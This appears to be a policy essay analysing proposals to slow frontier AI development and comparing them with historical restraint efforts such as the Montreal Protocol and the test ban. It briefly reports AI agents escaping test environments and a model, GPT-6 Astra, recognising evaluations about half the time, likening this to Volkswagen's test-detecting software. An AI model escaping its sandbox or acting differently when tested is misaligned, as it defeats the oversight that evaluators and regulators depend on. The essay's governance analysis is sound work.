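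Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, is closer to Sacks's view. It argues that existing common law already covers harm done by AI and that only disclosure rules need to be added for the next few years. Amodei wants to keep liability at full strength and add regulation, "not either alone". Mowshowitz quotes this passage and agrees with it. The common law may well be enough for ordinary accidents, but the companies themselves warn of accidents that might leave nobody able to pay damages.

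### Sixty to ninety days

The law Amodei proposes would apply only to frontier companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, they would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for biological, cybersecurity and national security dangers, and for loss of control. Regulators could block a release, an internal use or a training run. Every frontier company would also have to accept embedded evaluators.

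The two remaining principles deal with speed. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, so that no one could train or deploy a model beyond a certain level without correspondingly better safeguards. He would have a qualified agency set the levels and doesn't suggest any himself. He is more specific about recursive self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to advance later frontier models, except for safety work, and the agency could extend the period. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everybody, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes.

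How much such a wait slows a company depends on how much the new model helps. Suppose that the next generation takes 26 weeks of work with the old model. The company works at the old speed during the wait and faster afterwards:

| How much the new model speeds up the work | No wait | 14 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 20 weeks | 20.5 weeks | 23 weeks |
| 2 times | 13 weeks | 14 weeks | 19.4 weeks |
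| 5 times | 5.2 weeks | 6.8 weeks | 15.5 weeks |

With a modest speed-up, even the 90-day wait adds only three weeks to the time between generations. When AI does most of the work, that wait triples the time. If the new model could build its successor almost instantly, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. The rule therefore has little effect now but would have a large one if the process Amodei fears begins, which fits his comparison with the control rod of a nuclear reactor, quoted by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

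A company could get round the rule by improving its models in small steps, none of which counted as "much more capable", or by using an unfinished version of the model before the period set by the rule began. It could also present research as safety work when the results were useful for both safety and capabilities, as methods for making a model follow instructions often are. Evaluators who read the company's job records could catch crude evasions, but they would have to argue with its engineers about subtler ones.

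Mowshowitz doubts that the risk reports would constrain an unwilling company either. He expects that xAI or Meta could satisfy such a requirement on paper, and that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could too if they chose. The thresholds depend on work that nobody has done yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the same gap in OpenAI's June proposal, which specified how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it specified the tests, thresholds and assessors. Even if a bill became law quickly, it might not slow anyone down until an agency had put these in place.

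### Perplexity as a measure

Altman and Brockman's statement has two principles. The first is to limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, with limits that can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to be monitorability, meaning that people can follow what a model is doing. It proposes perplexity as a measure, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for perplexity eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

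A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Let p be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of −ln p over a test text is the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction. A value of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, for the right token. With natural logarithms, which are usual, Pachocki's figures work out as follows:

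| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The measure has stayed informative from one generation of models to the next, whereas most tests become too easy. It also captures progress that a cap on chips would miss. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* calls it "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

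The biggest weakness of a perplexity limit is that it doesn't cover what developers do after pre-training. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph is that GPT-5.2 scored only slightly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI built its reasoning models in those years, and a perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A developer that reached a limit today could stop pre-training and use its chips for reinforcement learning instead.

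Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose the values of −ln p for a text add up to 800. If a company divides the text into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If it divides the same text into 900 larger tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.89, though the model predicts the text equally well. A company near a limit would prefer the second method. A regulator could solve this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but the score also depends on which text is used. OpenAI reports scores on its own internal code, which rivals cannot use, and a model trained on little code would score badly on it even if it were good at other things. Microsoft's head of AI objects that the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set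 AI Safety Limits*.

Pachocki adds that nobody knows the lowest score a perfect predictor could reach. As models approach it, small reductions in perplexity will bring larger gains in ability, so a limit would have to become finer just when the measurement mattered most. He doesn't propose a first limit or a date. According to UA.News, the proposal differs from Amodei's plan mainly in enforcement, because OpenAI doesn't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI had been clearer in June, when it wrote that "democratic governments" must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

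### What the law already requires

Existing laws mainly require developers to report on their models rather than delay them. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing a set amount of training computation. The developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can demand that it restrict or withdraw a model. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, to issue a report no later than the release of each new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. A company may therefore have to postpone a release until it finishes the required paperwork, but neither law sets a minimum time between finishing a model and using it.

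California's law gives an early sign of how companies treat such duties. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic prepared one framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as well, so it has one document for the law and another "for real". A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September asked all frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The letter is not binding, and it says such a framework would not replace state or federal action. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further.

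### Capture, Trump and Nvidia

Since 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of frightening the public so it can write the rules for its own industry. Large companies can afford auditors and months of tests, but a newcomer may not be able to. The New Indian Express's columnist cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and has it run for its own benefit. A checkpoint that every new model must pass could then lock in the companies' ranking from when the law took effect.

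Bengio rejects the charge because a slowdown "would cost them money", Infobae reports. Delayed sales would, but a company may lose sales and still be better off if its rivals stop forcing it to spend. In the prisoner's dilemma with the lower risk of disaster, each company's expected payoff rises from 4 to 5 when both slow down, despite the delay. A better defence is that Amodei's proposal would narrow the leaders' advantage, because it exempts smaller companies and a capability threshold would hold the leaders back while others caught up.

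Critics who suspect regulatory capture have some evidence. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of its lobbyists then promised to revise it, partly over whether federal rules would override state laws, according to UA.News. In the same article, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies capture a regulator slowly and mostly behind closed doors, while the public is arguing about AI in the open and distrusts the industry. The Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic in March also fits badly with the idea that the company controls the government. The risk of capture is still a good reason to read a bill closely, particularly for who pays for the audits and who appoints the auditors, but it is not a reason to think that the danger from AI is invented.

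President Trump's refusal is the larger obstacle. The day before the Security Council met, he told the General Assembly that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in", though it would watch the technology through the Department of Justice, The Times of Israel reported. Earlier that month, he had asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Stigler would answer that industry leaders seek regulation that bankrupts other companies. Trump also said that the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right, the country has more room to slow down than its AI companies say.

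His administration has delayed models when it wanted to. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Congressman Ted Lieu complained that the department had to use an export law to keep the Mythos and Fable models from the public for a time. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that Lieu's July bill would require companies to report incidents and allow responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. So the government already delays releases, but it does so case by case and without published criteria, which makes it hard for companies to plan and for anyone else to check its decisions.

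Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than slowing AI down, and have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that safety experts think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Lawmakers expect to take up AI regulation again when the new Congress meets in January, according to Gupta. Any bill will need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

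The evidence about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier developers use, is thin. The New Indian Express's columnist writes that the heads of Nvidia, Meta and SpaceXAI each telephoned Trump in August and blocked a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the three leading laboratories. He gives no source for the calls. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models, but its argument, which is close to Sacks's, could still be sound. The company's record is also mixed. Nvidia signed the White House accord, and Infobae lists it among the funders of Bengio's LawZero.

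### How much room China leaves

American law would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. Amodei argues that a Chinese lead would let projects tied to the Communist Party dominate democracies militarily, and that those projects would take risks that American companies are careful to avoid. He therefore wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He proposes limiting China's access to chips, its remote use of foreign data centres, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model.

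Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which anybody can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models, so this gap is a rough measure of the American lead over China. If American companies slow to a fraction s of their usual speed while Chinese developers keep theirs, the Chinese developers catch up after 4/(1 − s) months.

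The followers would probably not keep their speed. They learn from the leaders' published methods, from the answers of their models and from seeing what is possible. If a share k of their progress depends on the leaders' progress, they need 4/((1 − k)(1 − s)) months. With k at one-half, the time doubles:

| American speed | Followers unaffected | Half of followers' progress depends on leaders |
|---|---|---|
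| Three-quarters of usual | 16 months | 32 months |
| Half of usual | 8 months | 16 months |
| Complete stop | 4 months | 8 months |

On these figures, a six-week stop would use up at most six weeks of a lead of about 17 weeks. A year at half speed would use up all of the lead if the followers were unaffected, and three-quarters of it if half of their progress depended on the leaders. Nobody has measured that share, k, and it should shrink as the followers draw level and have less to copy. This also creates a tension in Amodei's programme, because a successful crackdown on distillation would lengthen the American lead but make Chinese developers depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

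The four-month estimate may be too high or too low because Epoch compares models that people can use. American companies have better models internally, and Chinese developers may keep their best models private too. The difference in computing power suggests a larger American lead. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). A Chinese company that caught up by imitation might find it hard to pull ahead when China has a fifth of the American capacity.

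The benefit of a lead is also unclear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks which abilities matter, by how much and for how long. Drones, for example, need factories, minerals and trained crews as well as a good model. He adds that Beijing might see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act is running out, and cites a 2025 report which warned that China could attack Taiwan or American AI projects before it was too late. So a lead that gives American developers time to be careful could also make China take more risks.

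### What Beijing has said

China's officials express more support for global rules than Trump does. When the Security Council first discussed AI in 2023, China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to The Times of Israel. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither statement commits Chinese companies to slow their AI training, and a government whose companies are behind has an obvious interest in rules that hold back the companies ahead.

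Chinese developers have said less about pace. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul promise of 2024 not to deploy a model whose risks exceeded its own thresholds, but the promise has the same weakness for Zhipu as for every other signatory. That year DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. His remark supports the view that export controls slow Chinese companies, and suggests that they would use more chips if they had them. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown days after it had reportedly filed for a share listing. This suspicion of self-interest is much like Sacks's, so critics in Washington and Shanghai may need the same reassurance.

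The US and China had already declared in November 2024 that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI, The Korea Times notes. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Reuters reported. In a note to his second essay, Amodei praises the reporting channel and the encouragement of further cooperation, but neither limits any developer's pace.

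The hotline may still matter later. In the KU Leuven model, a state that is behind stops racing once it fears a catastrophe more, and The New Indian Express's columnist points out that taking away its chips doesn't raise that fear. Reports of American agents that broke out of their test environments might raise it. The columnist complains that Amodei's first essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing such reports with Beijing.

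### What can be counted

Amodei's plan for China has four levels, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause, which he thinks is unlikely. He compares the speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the American–Soviet limits on missiles. A columnist in The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can observe a rate of self-improvement from outside.

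Some inputs to AI development are easy to see, because a large data centre needs buildings, cooling and a grid connection, and only a few factories make the most advanced chips. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* therefore proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of data centres each may add. If a chip and its share of the cooling draw two kilowatts, a gigawatt runs about 500,000 chips, which would be hard to hide. Such a cap is crude because it would also hold back ordinary uses of AI. It also would not hold the pace constant. If developers halved the computing power they needed for a given result every year, the same gigawatts would do twice as much each year as the year before.

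Counting a country's chips does not show how it uses them, because the same chips also do ordinary work, as EM360Tech notes. Suppose a country agrees to use no more than 30% of its chips for research but secretly uses 60%. It would be doing twice the research allowed, yet its buildings and chip count would stay the same, and its electricity bill might hardly change.

Only someone with access to the chips or the records could detect this. The Chip Security bill, one of the chip export bills Amodei supports, would require exported chips to be able to report their location. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated software that does this. Knowing a chip's location helps against smuggling but does not show whether the chip is training a model or answering a customer. Fist and colleagues want the government to speed up work on technology that would let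 parties who distrust each other verify an agreement, which suggests that it is still far from use.

METR's team at Anthropic has tried the most direct method of verification, reading a company's records from inside. Anthropic was a willing host, and the US government had no reason to hide anything from METR. To verify a treaty, Chinese inspectors or people they trusted would need similar access to OpenAI, and Americans would need it to DeepSeek. Even Anthropic limits what METR may see.

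## What do earlier attempts to restrain a technology show?

Negotiators have struggled to verify restraint since 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. That offer and five later attempts to restrain a technology differ in how many parties had to agree, how much money they stood to lose, what alternatives they had, how easily others could detect a breach, and what penalty violators would face.

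| Case | Actors | Money at stake | Detecting a breach | Substitute | Penalty | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Two that mattered | Little; military power was at stake | Hard without inspectors | None for a state that wanted the bomb | Severe, with no veto | It never began |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Three nuclear powers | Little | Easy in the air, hard underground | Underground tests | None | Yes, above ground |
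| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | A small research community | Little as yet | Hard until someone published | Other experiments, weakened bacteria | Loss of standing, later of grants | Seven months, then guidelines |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A few large producers, many states | About 2% of DuPont's sales | Easy in total, from air samples | New refrigerants | Trade restrictions | Yes |
| INPO, 1979 | A few dozen utilities | Income from a closed plant | Easy for visiting inspectors | None needed, since plants kept running | Dearer insurance, closure by the regulator | Yes |
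| Responsible Care, 1989 | About 180 firms | Cost of cutting pollution | Hard, since firms assessed themselves | Cleaner processes | Expulsion, never used | The programme did, with little effect |

Restraint held in four of the six cases, though in two of those it covered less than people often assume.

### The Baruch Plan and the test ban

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, made the first offer to put it under international control. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had proposed a UN authority that would own all the raw material for bombs and run every dangerous plant. It would have spread the plants across several countries, so that no state would be left far behind if the scheme collapsed. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American offer that June, made the committee's plan harsher. According to *International Control of Powerful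 Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto in the Security Council, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The United States would have given up its bombs last, so it could have learned Soviet secrets and then backed out having given up little.

The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. It would have required states to destroy all atomic weapons within three months and left each country to punish its own violators. In December ten states voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

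Bengio blames a race that neither side would leave first, and the dispute over when each side should disarm fits that description. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed for several other reasons too. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda, and both kept working on bombs throughout the talks. Baruch's penalties were the toughest of the six cases, but they didn't help because the only real sanction against a great power was war, whatever the rules on vetoes.

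The Soviet Union also had reason to think the plan would make American dominance permanent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead. Amodei wants to slow down while keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible, and Beijing could raise the same objection to that.

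The test ban succeeded partly because it required less. It began with an informal pause. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, having just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain continued until the autumn and the Soviet Union resumed before then, but by November all three had stopped. They had no treaty and no inspectors, yet the pause lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961 with a series of tests prepared in secret, and the United States resumed underground testing two weeks later. So rivals can pause together without a formal agreement for much longer than any AI company has paused, but one that secretly prepares to resume can gain a head start.

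In June 1963 President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, and parents were worried about fallout in milk. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance; it "banned only what could be seen", as a columnist in The New Indian Express puts it. The signatories kept to it, while France and China, which did not sign, tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

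The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963, nearly all of them underground. AI companies might likewise keep an agreement to delay releases while continuing, out of public view, the internal use that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

### Recombinant DNA and CFCs

The biologists who first learned to splice DNA from different organisms restrained themselves before anyone had been hurt. Paul Berg had already postponed a risky experiment of his own. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, one of which involved adding genes from tumour viruses to bacteria. Researchers appear to have complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with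 safety rules graded by risk. For some experiments, they required bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would ban some AI research as well as large training runs, and it cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept such bans. But the biologists accepted only a seven-month delay to certain experiments, followed by rules that the US government later relaxed. The conference also recommended that research continue, as *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) notes. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for Anthropic's postponement than for an indefinite ban.

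The moratorium also bound researchers more than firms. A university biologist who ignored it could lose grants, publications and the respect of colleagues. In 1976 the US government turned the Asilomar rules into guidelines that bound laboratories with federal grants, while private companies complied voluntarily. Genentech, the first major company to build its business on the technique, started that same year, so no large biotechnology firm had to choose between observing the moratorium and serving its shareholders.

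The Montreal Protocol is a much closer test, because companies were already selling what the treaty restricted. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. In the 1970s it promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, then spent a decade arguing that the evidence was not good enough. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits, and a year later governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

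On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs beyond those the treaty required. Twenty days later, after a scientific panel had found ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, the company announced that it would phase them out.

Historians disagree about how far DuPont acted from conscience. The company expected American regulation, and a global limit would stop foreign rivals from taking the sales it lost. It also had a good chance of leading the market for substitutes, which would be more expensive and more profitable. Since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its sales, DuPont could survive even if the substitutes disappointed. It therefore supported limits as long as they bound its competitors, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do today, and within a year governments had agreed to such limits. But an AI company can't sell a harmless replacement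 for a more capable model, and Anthropic gets almost all its revenue from the models it proposes to slow down. Google, with its advertising income, is closer to DuPont in this respect, yet it was Google that kept releasing models through the autumn of 2026.

Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol in 1990 and 1992 from a cut in CFCs to a near-total ban, and almost every country joined. The treaty bars members from trading CFCs with non-members, which gave countries a reason to join. Being able to detect violations also helped. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. The scientists could measure the gas in the air without anyone's permission to enter a factory, but AI training leaves no such trace in the air.

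### Two industries that policed themselves

Within nine months of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They did so because another accident at any plant might have closed all the others, and because a presidential commission had told them to set higher standards. INPO sends teams of experts to inspect each plant, grades it, and discusses the grades at a meeting of the utilities' chief executives. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

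The chemical industry made a similar start. A leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30% a decade before. In October 1989 the big companies launched the Responsible Care programme through their trade association, which required all its members to take part. It had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but no outside inspectors.

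King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared the toxicity-weighted emissions of members and non-members. The firms that joined were dirtier than others in their lines of business. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members from 1990 to 1996. In a stricter analysis, which depended on firms that joined or left during those years, membership made no significant difference. The industry as a whole cut its emissions by nearly half, so public pressure may have been working, perhaps even more on firms outside the programme. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. Neither possibility is much evidence that joining made a firm cleaner.

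The codes required firms to reduce pollution continually without specifying an amount. A firm could hardly break such a rule, even though outsiders could look up its emissions. By the time of the study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox add that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another, a difficulty that AI companies would share.

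INPO had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it. It twice gave the commission its assessments of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, on whose work King and Lenox rely, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He judged INPO highly successful, but the commission tightened its rules in the same years, and nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement INPO caused.

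INPO also had an easier task than a pact among AI companies would have. Most utilities were regional monopolies, so one that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to the others. INPO also did not ask utilities to produce less. American reactors ran at less than 60% of capacity in 1980 and close to 90% by 2000, because well-run plants break down less often. INPO's success is good evidence that competitors can enforce careful conduct on one another when it is profitable, but weak evidence that they can enforce delay.

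The chemical industry eventually moved towards INPO's model. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and a mandatory security programme that third parties verified, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox helped improve Responsible Care, and that effective programmes need impartial checks and an outside threat. The White House accord has the outside auditors that Responsible Care at first lacked but, like the old codes, sets no limits on companies.

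### Technologies that people left alone

Nobody had to sign a treaty for some technologies to stall. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger:

- Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research.
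- Many countries have blocked or slowed nuclear power, some at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. Safety regulation in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers could have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran such a trial until several vaccines had already been approved by the usual route.

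In each case, social norms and the rules built on them outweighed a large potential benefit. Regulators were cautious partly because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. An AI licensing authority would probably face the same pressure, so it might slow developers more than its founders intended.

The main weakness of these cases is that the benefits would have gone largely to the public. Cleaner air or a cooler climate does not make one company rich, so it isn't clear how strongly anyone was tempted to pursue these technologies. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt the lesson. AI companies, by contrast, are already earning tens of billions of dollars. The comparison is also weaker because the taboo on geoengineering took hold while the field was small, whereas thousands of people have already built careers in AI. And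 a country that builds half as many reactors has roughly half as many to worry about, but a single AI system might endanger everyone. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists about a dozen other plausible cases, including CFCs, that the organisation had not yet investigated.

In her 2022 essay for AI Impacts on slowing down AI, Katja Grace argued more broadly that people make real choices about technology, "in the face of economic forces that are feebler than commonly thought". Her examples include penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while infections killed hundreds of thousands of people a year. Countries with very different cultures have also held back from cloning humans or editing their genes, without a treaty requiring it. These examples show that valuable technologies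 don't always arrive as fast as they could, but they are weaker evidence about a product that several rich companies are already selling.

Grace also questioned whether AI developers are in an arms race. In her example, two players each have 10 units of wealth. Building AI costs 1 unit, and a player that builds alone takes the other's 10, unless the AI destroys everything. With a 50% chance of destruction, building alone is worth −1 on average, so neither player wants to build if the other doesn't. With the same wealth and building cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is below 45% and a stag hunt between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither player wants to build, even if the other does.

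In a more complex model, she gives badly controlled AI only a 7% chance of causing doom and assumes that the rival spends nothing on safety. A player still does best by putting everything into safety, because half the benefit of its work reaches the rival, who then wins with a safer system. She says the numbers are invented, but a company that claims it has to race is also making assumptions about them, stated or not.

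### Races that rested on a mistake

People can also race when their incentives give them no good reason to. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. A city cannot learn whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers by watching other cities pull them in. Grace is describing a mistake about the prize, but rivals can also be mistaken about each other.

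In the late 1950s many American politicians, including Kennedy, believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, a lead they called the "missile gap". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds within a few years. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, it cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was even lower, and the United States was ahead.

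The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. The armed forces and manufacturers had their own reasons for wanting them, and the Soviet Union was a real adversary, so the mistake explains only part of the build-up. But the Soviet Union responded with its own build-up, and by the end of the decade it had become the kind of rival the Americans had once imagined.

The atomic bomb has a similar history. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, though Zaidi and Dafoe note that the German programme did not progress far. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Bengio is asking today's researchers to do what Rotblat did,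 and the precedent suggests that few will.

AI companies can compare their rivals' released models but have to guess at the unreleased ones, so they could easily make the same kind of mistake. Embedded evaluators might correct an overestimate, but the missile gap suggests that a correction won't necessarily slow anyone down once money, factories and careers depend on the race.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

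People who want to restrain AI tend to cite Montreal and Asilomar, while people who think restraint is hopeless cite Baruch. Neither choice of examples shows how often restraint succeeds. If only 5 of 100 attempts succeeded, and historians wrote about all 5 successes but only 5 of the failures, half the attempts in the history books would be successes. Verified arms control is also mostly nuclear. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones for all other weapons since the Second World War. Less famous attempts failed, such as the American–Soviet talks of the late 1970s on banning anti-satellite weapons. Almost any spacecraft that can approach a satellite can damage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle.

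None of the four successes combined large private profits with weak detection. Where breaches are hard to detect and the temptation is strong, cheating has sometimes gone on for years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which provided for no inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for almost two decades. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced the pollution in the exhaust while they lasted. Researchers caught the company by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The Volkswagen case is a worrying precedent for any limit on AI that depends on tests, because GPT-6 Astra recognised that it was being tested about half the time.

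The successful efforts had mostly practical features in common. Few parties had to agree at the start, and restraint was a small burden compared with everything else they did. They also had an acceptable alternative, such as testing underground, selling another gas or running a reactor more carefully. In three of the four cases, others could detect a serious breach. A frightening event often came first, but that was not always enough, since the Baruch Plan failed despite Hiroshima and Responsible Care was ineffective despite Bhopal. Formal penalties mattered less than one might expect, since the test ban had none. They seem to matter most when firms could otherwise profit by cheating, as in the chemical industry.

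AI clearly has the first of these features, because only a handful of American companies and a few Chinese ones are near the frontier. It has had warnings too, though the escapes of 2026 were much less severe than Bhopal. Companies that slow down can partly make up for it by selling their existing models, but only for weeks or months. Slowing down is especially costly for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no other large business to fall back on. Outsiders can detect a release but can't yet detect most training or internal use, and no government penalises a company for moving too fast. AI developers today therefore resemble the chemical firms of 1989 more than the CFC producers of 1987. Governments could supply the missing inspectors and penalties, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for INPO, but making the race less profitable would be harder.
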